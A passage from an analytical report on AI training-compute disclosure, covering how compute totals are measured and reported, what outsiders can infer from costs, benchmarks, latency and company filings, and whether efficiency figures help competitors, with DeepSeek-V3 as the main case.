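The developers assumed a constant 560 watts per chip, so neither number measures energy efficiency. For Llama, Meta used the chip's rated 700 watts, which gives about 490 billion operations per joule. When the wattage is fixed, energy is proportional to chip-hours and reveals nothing beyond utilisation. A figure from an electricity meter would reveal more if readers knew what the meter covered. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building overheads. Under those multipliers,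 a developer that reported energy for the whole facility would look about half as efficient as one that reported only the chips.

Compute and training cost together also give the cost per operation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts pre-training at $5.328 million, or about $1.44 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller model that took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and cost an estimated €500,000, or about €8.80 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Before adjusting for the exchange rate, EngGPT2 cost about six times as much per operation as DeepSeek-V3.

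Nearly all of this gap comes from slower chips and lower utilisation. EngGPT2's developers used older A100 chips, which have about a third of the peak speed of DeepSeek's H800s, and achieved 21% utilisation against DeepSeek's 39%. Poor purchasing does not explain the gap, because both developers assumed a price of 2 dollars or euros per chip-hour.

To work out the price a company paid per chip-hour, an outsider needs the number of chip-hours as well as compute, and a cost figure based on actual bills. DeepSeek's cost figure doesn't reveal the price it paid because the figure assumes $2 per chip-hour. Outsiders can't easily work out the price from engineering details either. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted that DeepSeek-V3 would take 2.5 million chip-hours and cost $2.9 million, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million. The predicted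 hours were close, but the predicted cost was almost 50% too low because the paper assumed a much lower hourly price.

### How developers measure the total

All these calculations assume that the compute figure is an independent measurement, and sometimes it isn't. The Commission's guidelines accept two methods. The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design, usually with the shortcut. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

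compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If a developer uses the hardware-based method with an assumed utilisation of 50%, a competitor who divides the total by the chip-hours will only recover that 50% and learn nothing about the actual utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% in two of its examples, where it had chip-hours but no record of utilisation.

The two methods usually agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4-fold. The difference may sometimes be much larger. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If this is Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, as its size and chips suggest, the architecture-based figure in *ÜberWeb* is only 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth as much. The chip-hours might include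 work that the architecture-based method leaves out, or utilisation might have been far below 50%.

The inputs used to calculate a compute total can be more sensitive than the total. An architecture-based estimate requires the number of active parameters and tokens, while a hardware-based one requires the number of chips, the duration and the utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, partly because companies tend to guard architecture and dataset size more closely than hardware details. Yet they also propose that developers report both estimates so that officials can check one against the other. An official with the inputs to both would know almost everything derived above except energy use and prices.

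The Commission lets developers choose their method but expects them to document their assumptions. It also allows a 30% error in the compute total. With that error, Llama's implied utilisation could be anywhere from 24% to 45%, which is hardly more informative than the typical range. DeepSeek-V3's implied active parameters would be between 29 and 54 billion, which is still precise enough to show that it activates far fewer parameters than Llama.

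### What counts toward the total

The meaning of a compute figure also depends on which activities it includes. The Frontier Model Forum wants to count only the work that produced the final model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that narrow rules let developers move work into exempt activities and report misleadingly low totals. They would count all the compute a project uses and require an itemised, auditable report. The Commission's rules fall between these two positions.

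| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Left out | Left out | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data | No specific rule | Counted, including discarded samples | Counted |
| Training a private teacher model | No specific rule | Left out | Counted |
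| Safety testing | No specific rule | Left out | May be left out |

The Commission's column describes the cumulative total, which determines whether a model faces the heavier duties for systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Two models from the same company could therefore have official totals calculated under different rules.

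A rival learns the most about the finished training method from a narrow compute count. The count gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to repeat the final run, and it is easy to combine with token counts and chip-hours. It does not show how much compute the developer used to find the method, or whether a stronger model helped. Casper and colleagues point out, for example, that DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of under $6 million excludes R1.

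A single compute total for the whole project would show the scale of a company's research effort but obscure the efficiency of any one run, since a rival could not separate the final training run from the failed ones. Itemising the total removes that protection. A public breakdown could show how much a developer relied on synthetic data, distillation or experiments, which would reveal much more about its strategy. The proposal compares these reports to the financial records that companies send to government bodies, so they need not be public.

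Including the compute used to generate synthetic data can substantially inflate a reported total. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. Suppose all the training data comes from this process and the generating model is the same size as the new one. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating ten tokens for each one kept takes 20. Training on the kept token takes another 6. The total is more than four times the compute of the training run alone, and a competitor who applied the usual division would overestimate the model's active parameters by the same factor.

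Counting repeated calculations has a smaller effect. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. A developer that repeated it because its chips had too little memory would then appear to have worse algorithms, when the difference was in its hardware.

Safety work is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, so that reporting rules don't discourage them. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding training techniques just because they are meant for safety, since they can also make a model more capable.

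### One model with three totals

The 4-billion-parameter model in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* shows how much reporting rules can matter. It was distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The operation counts here are double the published ones, to match the usual counting convention.

The training run alone took about 4.0 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the teacher's outputs brings the total to 6.8 × 10²², which is probably the figure the Commission's cumulative count would give. Adding the teacher's training brings it to 8.1 × 10²³. Dividing each figure by six times the number of tokens implies 3.9 billion active parameters for the training run alone, 6.7 billion with the teacher's outputs included, and 79 billion with the teacher's training included as well.

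Even under the rules proposed by Casper and colleagues, it is unclear which total is right. The rules would exempt freely downloadable models, such as this teacher. But Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count one that the same developer released shortly before the new project began, for example within six months. The total could therefore change twelvefold depending on the project's start date.

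The largest total is 20 times the smallest, though the model and its test scores are the same. A competitor who compared one developer's narrow count with another's broad one could easily mistake a gap that large for evidence of better algorithms.

Similar headline figures can also cover different amounts of work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) estimates that its whole project used about 5 gigawatt-hours of energy, based on 9 million allocated chip-hours. The original Apertus model used about the same amount for pre-training alone. The new version's logged production runs took about 2 million chip-hours, or 1.1 gigawatt-hours. The original therefore appears to have used either about as much energy as the new version or nearly five times as much, depending on which figure is used for the new version.

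## What developers publish and what outsiders can estimate

Developers of most open models publish enough for anyone to calculate the training compute, so reporting the figure would not reveal it to competitors. For the leading closed models, outsiders have only rough estimates, and two published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of about 60.

### Which companies publish the figure

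The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest record of what companies disclose voluntarily. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, nine of them about compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69.

Part of that fall comes from a harder test. The researchers wrote 55 new criteria, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. Only seven companies sent in their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But the harder test can't explain why some companies fell much further than others. Amazon lost 2 points and Anthropic 5, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral, which sent no report in 2025, lost 37.

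Compute was one of the least transparent topics. The average company met about a quarter of the nine criteria.

| Company and model | Compute criteria met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3), Writer (Palmyra X5) | 9 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 4 |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Meta (Llama 4) | 2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), Google (Gemini 2.5), xAI (Grok 3) | 1 |
| Anthropic (Claude 4), Midjourney (V7), Mistral (Medium 3), OpenAI (o3) | 0 |

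A company could earn one point just by naming its compute supplier. DeepSeek earned its four points for disclosing the length of the final training run, the chips, the supplier and how it divided compute among its teams. IBM and Writer disclosed both the compute for the final training run and the larger total that includes experiments, and no other company disclosed either figure. Both sell mainly to businesses, and their models were cheap. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least.

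AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training compute of 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, along with its energy use and carbon emissions, but reported none of the three in 2025. It remained relatively transparent overall, with a total score of 66, the third highest of the 13 developers.

There seems to be no 2026 edition of the transparency index yet. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 results, and Stanford HAI's separate annual survey, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), repeats the finding that transparency declined in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the table, so these scores don't show whether either company states the compute used to train its newest models.

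### Figures that anyone can calculate

*What Carries Forward?*, a more recent audit from October 2026, applied 24 of the Index's criteria to 41 open models or groups of models, and only two met the criterion for final-run compute. Taken alone, that result makes open developers look far more secretive than they are.

To meet the criterion, a developer must state the amount of compute and describe how it measured or estimated it. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B but failed because its report did not explain the method. Other developers gave chip-hours or a compute budget without making clear which stages of training those figures covered. DeepSeek-V3 also failed, although its developer published the numbers of active parameters, training tokens and chip-hours.

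A competitor can estimate an open model's training compute even if the developer doesn't meet the criterion. Developers disclosed how much data they used for 37 of the 41 entries, and anyone can download an open model and count its parameters. Multiplying the parameter count by the number of training tokens, and then by six, gives the usual estimate of compute.

Developers seem to be disclosing less over time, though unevenly. DeepSeek met six of the audit's 24 criteria for each of its first three entries, then five for V3, four for V3.2 and three for V4-Flash. Those scores cover data and training methods as well as compute. Across all the model families, later releases lost credit on a compute criterion ten times and gained it six times. According to the audit, a lost point doesn't prove that a developer withheld anything on purpose.

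Meta also began to disclose less, releasing no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship (Stanford University, 2025). Epoch AI could still estimate the compute for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in that generation, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while Meta was training it, because it knew the model's parameter count and dataset size.

### Hints about thresholds and cost

Some developers give partial information about training compute but no total. Anthropic, for example, reportedly said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below a regulatory compute threshold. Such a statement gives outsiders an upper limit but reveals little else unless they already have a lower limit.

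Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would pay for 15 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. Outsiders could therefore use the comments about cost to estimate the compute to within a factor of about three either way.

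Comparisons can also reveal information about training compute, sometimes another company's. OpenAI had refused to publish GPT-4's training compute, but Inflection AI, a smaller American developer, said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% as much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection AI had reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, an earlier and weaker model. If Inflection-2.5 took at least as much, and the 40% figure is accurate, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

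Inflection AI evidently thought it knew how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It may have had private information, or it may just have relied on public estimates.

### Estimating a training run from outside

When a developer publishes neither the compute nor the parameters and tokens, the next best evidence is the hardware, though outsiders usually have to assume a utilisation. Epoch AI works through an early OpenAI image model, ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation:

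2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI had published the chip-days, so utilisation was the only real guess. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to take the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. For Mistral Large, it combined a known training cost with a cloud provider's prices to estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It expects the true value to lie within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate, 10 of a likely one and 31 of a speculative one, each with 90% probability. The top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

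Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated nine of its training compute estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative, and gave no number for eight of the speculative ones. None of the nine high-precision estimates was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Two of the nine were for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3, although xAI met only one of the Index's compute criteria. Elon Musk and xAI had talked publicly about the company's chips and training times, and Epoch AI used this information to estimate Grok-3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that scores badly for transparency may still have disclosed most of what rivals need to estimate its compute.

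### Estimating compute from test scores

For many closed models, the public knows neither the data nor the hardware, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It collects scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA for models whose compute is known, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each test. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median across the tests. Because methods improve over time, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

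Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute as if the models were closed. The average error was a factor of 2.2, and 90% of errors fell between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. The table shows four of these tests.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimated ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
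| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

An average error of 2.2 is better than one might expect, but a competitor can't use the method to learn how much compute a developer actually used, because test scores only indicate a model's effective compute. The last column is therefore a rough efficiency factor, and DeepSeek-V2 probably has the highest one partly because DeepSeek trained it unusually efficiently.

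Outsiders can't work out that column without the true compute total, the only number they lack until the developer publishes it. A rival who estimates compute from test scores alone has to assume that the developer's efficiency was typical, so the estimate can't show whether it was. Epoch AI warns researchers about this circularity and tells them to exclude such estimates when studying how performance depends on compute.

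Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently estimated from its test scores, while the MIT study used about 4 × 10²⁷. Anyone judging the model's efficiency by comparing its scores with its compute would find it about 60 times as efficient with Epoch AI's figure as with the MIT study's.

Estimating training compute from test scores also doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores depend partly on how long they reason before answering. Epoch AI therefore did not use this method for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so outsiders have lost one of their main ways to estimate compute for the models they know least about.

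### What response times and prices reveal

Anyone who can use a model can time its responses. In September 2026, Epoch AI published measurements of how long four closed models took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Epoch turned off reasoning and asked for a one-word reply so that most of the wait on long prompts would come from processing the prompt.

The way the wait grows gives a clue to the architecture. In a model with full attention, each token attends to every earlier token, so the work rises with the square of the prompt's length. Cheaper forms of attention come closer to rising in a straight line. Epoch AI fitted this equation, where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens:

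waiting time = α + βx + γx²

A large γ suggests full attention. It was 8.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 10.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Adding 10,000 tokens made Terra about 0.07 seconds slower on a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds slower on a prompt of a million. For Sonnet, the added delay was 0.13 seconds in both cases. The results for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to be conclusive, although they were compatible with delay rising linearly with prompt length.

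Prices are consistent with this. OpenAI charged twice as much for input once a prompt passed 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charged the same rate at any length. Epoch AI treats prices as weak evidence because a company can set them for reasons unrelated to cost.

The same test can also detect changes between releases. The value of γ was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI changed the model or the system that runs it, but a competitor would know that something had changed and where to look.

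These results suggest that Anthropic has found a way to avoid much of the computation that full attention requires, which is closer to an actual technique than anything a compute total would show. They don't reveal how much compute went into training. The measurements for the four original models took fewer than 300 requests, so any rival could have made them.

### Data centres, leaks and company accounts

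Large data centres are hard to hide, and companies sometimes advertise them. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosed total power capacity to estimate that the company had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. It also knew a good deal about xAI's Colossus sites, but was less certain about Anthropic. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranged from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, because Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses.

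A company's stock of chips limits how much compute it can use in a training run. If OpenAI had used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for a single 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would have taken about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The real runs must have been smaller, since OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments, but outsiders can't tell how much smaller from this limit alone.

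Financial information gets out in several ways. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through the reporter Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. They showed costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that a competitor's stock-market filing disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. Companies also volunteer information that makes them look good. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI promoted its large lead in compute over Anthropic to investors.

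Public filings are more reliable than leaks, but they mostly report financial figures. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) used filings to estimate how much of two Chinese developers' R&D compute spending went to final training runs. The developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax had spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai $216 million.

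They included the models each company released from one quarter after the start of that year to one quarter after its end, assuming that spending comes a few months before release. They converted each model's estimated FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars. Because they did not know the companies' utilisation or what the companies paid per chip-hour, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values, mostly 15–35% utilisation for pre-training and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

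Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI was 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. The exact shares are uncertain. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of the company's training total, and it could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual operations than of spending.

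A rival could try to run this calculation in reverse, using a company's R&D spending to estimate the FLOP of its final runs. Those runs could account for anywhere from about 10% to 23% of the spending, and the utilisation and the price per chip-hour could each vary by a factor of two or more. Together, these uncertainties make the highest estimate about 11 times the lowest. The rival would still have to guess how to divide the total among the year's models.

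Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of the company's stock-market listing, made it possible to check an outside estimate of its compute spending. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (Kanchwala) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025. Before the filing, Epoch AI had estimated $6.8 billion for compute, according to Awesome Capital (2026). If the two figures cover the same things, the estimate was only 7% too low.

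But this mainly tested the accuracy of leaks, because Epoch AI had started from press reports of Anthropic's own projections. Those projections were for revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, or total spending of $9.7 billion. The prospectus shows revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, which imply costs of over $12 billion. The two totals treat some costs differently, so they are not strictly comparable, but the compute estimate was clearly much closer than the estimate of total spending.

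The prospectus also shows how quickly Anthropic's spending is growing. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion, against $433 million in all of 2023. Published figures for future spending differ, presumably because they count different things. Kanchwala's headline gives $518 billion, Forlini's (2026) is *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz (2026) counts roughly $800 billion in commitments in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

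A competitor can learn from such numbers how much training Anthropic can afford, which may matter more for planning than the size of any past run. But the numbers don't show how many operations went into a particular Claude model, so the competitor can't work out how efficiently Anthropic trained it. Rivals may know more than the public, for instance from employees who change jobs. That would weaken the case for secrecy, but there is little public evidence of how much rivals learn this way.

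### Why companies withhold the figure

Competition is the most obvious reason for withholding compute figures, and OpenAI and Google have both cited it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute may come to see it as a core advantage and keep it secret. This fits the pattern of disclosure, in which the companies with the most compute reveal the least about it. IBM and Writer, which published everything the Index asked for, had relatively cheap models and probably had less to lose by disclosing.

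Other motives could produce much the same pattern. Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to say little about their training data, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Outsiders can calculate the amount of data from a compute figure only if they know the model's size, and most open developers publish the amount of data anyway. Copyright probably explains silence about data much better than silence about compute.

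Legal thresholds give some developers a reason to be vague about training compute. EU law imposes heavier duties starting at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI found 22 models that it thought were below that level but could not rule out being above it. A company just under the threshold might prefer to avoid questions. This can't explain why companies far above the threshold don't disclose their compute, or why AI21 Labs stopped reporting after giving a figure about a seventeenth of the threshold.

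Some of the silence is probably just indifference. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and got reports from seven. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. OLMo is an even clearer case. *What Carries Forward?* gave credit for final-run compute to OLMo 2 but not to OLMo 3. OLMo's developers can hardly be hiding their methods from competitors, because they release their training code and describe their data in enough detail for others to obtain it.

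Competition is the best-supported explanation for why OpenAI and Google withhold training compute, because both companies have cited it. AI21's motive is less clear. It withdrew its energy and carbon figures at the same time, so it may have been worried about its environmental image. It may also have wanted to hide the amount of training data from competitors or copyright lawyers. AI21 releases its model's parameters, so anyone who knew the compute could work out roughly how many tokens it had used.

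## Whether knowing a rival's efficiency helps a competitor

A company can learn from a compute figure that a rival trains efficiently, but not how the rival does it. Knowing that a saving is possible has some value, mostly because it can lead a company to look for a method it would not otherwise have tried. The clearest evidence of competitors gaining from disclosure comes from cases where companies revealed their methods too.

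### What a competitor could do with the figure

A lab that learns a rival reached the same test scores with a tenth of the compute knows that such a saving is possible, which makes searching for it less risky. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect and gives two examples. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's system scored 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. The essay includes a secondhand report that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

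In both cases the imitators were reacting to what the system could do, which anyone could see without a compute figure. The figure gives competitors new information when the breakthrough is a way to reach an existing level of performance with less compute, because test scores alone would not show the reduction.

A lab could also use the figure to find out where it lags. But an outsider can estimate a frontier model's efficiency only to within about a factor of ten, and a rival's apparent lead may come from distillation. Labs can already compare themselves with open models whose compute anyone can calculate.

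A lab that learned a rival was more efficient might spend more on researchers and less on chips, and try to hire from that rival. New employees can bring methods with them, and the best-funded labs can afford to recruit. Epoch AI puts early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for purchasing power. But a compute total doesn't show which people to hire, and companies can find good researchers through papers and products. A lab's own setbacks may also lead it to recruit. SemiAnalysis describes how Meta began hiring aggressively in 2025 after its Llama 4 Behemoth model failed.

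The figure is less useful for setting prices. Once a developer has trained a model, it has spent the training money, so the lowest price it can charge depends mainly on the cost of serving users. Rivals might infer from a low training cost that a company can afford to release new models often, but they would see the releases anyway.

Investors might move money away from a developer that appeared to waste compute, which could hurt the developer even if no rival learned anything technical. Investors might also misread a figure that covers only the final training run.

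### Compute multipliers

AI companies guard individual methods much more closely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls a method that makes compute go further a "compute multiplier". With a multiplier of 2, a company can spend $5 million to get a result that would have cost $10 million. Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10.

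Even small efficiency gains are worth a lot of money. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* (jbetker, 2023) calculates that a 5% gain saves $5 million for a company with 4,000 chips that cost $25,000 each. At the same price per chip, a 5% gain across the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI would be worth about $2.1 billion. Better methods can also help more than buying hardware, because larger clusters lose some speed to communication between chips. In the post's example, a cluster with 20% more chips is only 18% faster.

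In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said that Anthropic told employees about a given multiplier only if they needed to know, and he compared this to how intelligence agencies compartmentalize information. Very few people could therefore leak all of the company's secrets, although more could leak one. He said some of the secrets were "like a one line equation", so a single conversation could presumably give them away. He guaranteed that a 1,000-person company where everyone knew every secret would have both a leaker and a spy.

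Amodei has been more open about efficiency in general. His essay gives the typical sizes of multipliers and his guess at the yearly rate of progress. Yet he declined to give an exact training cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saying only that it was "a few $10M's". He evidently had some reason to withhold the exact figure, but he didn't explain it.

A compute total would not reveal any single efficiency gain. Ten gains of 1.2x multiply to about 6.2x, so from outside they would look the same as one sixfold gain. Even if a single large gain stood out, a rival would still have to work out what produced it.

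In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei repeated his long-held view that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics such as raw compute and the quantity and quality of data. This view is consistent with guarding multipliers if they are valuable because they act like extra compute. It also implies that a rich competitor could make up for weaker methods by buying more chips.

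### What DeepSeek published

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gave the chip-hours, a training cost of about $5.6 million, and a detailed account of DeepSeek's methods. Anyone could also download the model.

One of the methods shows how much more useful a method's description is to a competitor than a figure for total training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips running the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

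DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with an adjustable number that it adds to each expert's score when the router chooses among them. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The number affects which experts process a token, but not how much weight their outputs get. An engineer at another company could start testing this method within days of reading about it, but no one could have deduced it from the chip-hours.

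DeepSeek also reported that 8-bit arithmetic worked in a very large training run, which it said no one had shown before. Knowing that this is possible would help a competitor that had avoided 8-bit training as too risky, because the competitor would know exactly which technique to try. It could not learn that from a low compute total.

### How investors and rivals reacted

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 had been public for a month before the stock market reacted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates V3 to December 26, 2024, and the reasoning model R1 to January 20, 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after outside analyses and data on R1's adoption had circulated. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT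 at the top of Apple's US chart by January 27.

Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%, reducing the company's value by roughly $590 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Broadcom, another chip company, fell more than 19%, and the US-listed shares of the chip manufacturer TSMC fell more than 15%.

The delay suggests that the cost figure alone was not enough to cause the sell-off, but it probably still mattered. Nvidia sells chips to whichever developers are winning, so a popular Chinese chatbot is not obviously bad news for the company unless investors also believe that the chatbot's developer needed very few chips. R1 and the app seem to have drawn attention to a cost figure that most investors had missed or ignored.

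The losses also fell largely on companies that supply AI developers. Meta competes directly with DeepSeek, but its shares rose nearly 2% on the day Nvidia's fell, according to CNBC Africa, apparently because some investors thought Meta could now build powerful models for less. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6%. Investors may have become less worried that strong Chinese models would hurt chip sales, although the two releases differed in many other ways.

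Fortune (2025), citing anonymous sources in The Information, reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" in response to DeepSeek. Two teams studied how DeepSeek had made training and running its models so cheap. According to The Decoder, the third looked into its training data, and the fourth considered how to restructure Meta's own models. The Stack reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts days later that DeepSeek had "advances that we will hope to implement in our systems". He said it was probably too early to have a strong opinion on what this meant for infrastructure spending, and Meta kept its plan to invest $60–65 billion that year.

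Meta's response is the best evidence in this case that an efficiency figure can influence a competitor. DeepSeek's low cost was apparently a large part of what alarmed Meta, which assigned two teams to explain it. But those teams had a technical report and a downloadable model to study. If DeepSeek had published only its compute total and kept the model closed, Meta would have had a similar reason to investigate but far less to study.

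OpenAI's reaction is harder to connect to the figure. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on January 31. A good, cheap competitor at the top of the app charts was reason enough to cut prices. OpenAI had surely been developing o3-mini long before R1 came out, since the releases were only 11 days apart. OpenAI also suggested that DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, but that complaint is about access to OpenAI's outputs, not either company's compute.

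### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

Amodei argued that the industry should not have been surprised. He assumed fourfold progress a year and judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than the leading American models by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in compute. By those estimates, a model that cost one-eighth as much as American models from a year earlier would have been "on trend".

His own numbers roughly support this. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about 5.4 times cheaper. Amodei compared V3 with American models that were seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling to allow for the difference in quality. But "a few" tens of millions could also mean $20 million or $50 million, which would make V3 3.6 to 9 times cheaper.

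How much a competitor learns from an efficiency figure depends on how efficient it already is. DeepSeek's efficiency looks much more impressive next to Meta's. V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, and came out five months later. Amodei's trend would predict only a 1.8-fold saving over that period. This may help explain why Meta reportedly set up war rooms while Amodei was relatively calm.

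Amodei was not a neutral judge, since DeepSeek was a competitor and he was writing to defend limits on chip exports to China. His fourfold rate was also a guess, and published estimates vary widely. Still, he was better placed to judge than most investors. He wrote that Anthropic had noticed V3 when it came out, a month before the market reacted, and called Nvidia's fall "baffling". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that people who had not followed the technology closely had missed the earlier steps in a long decline in costs.

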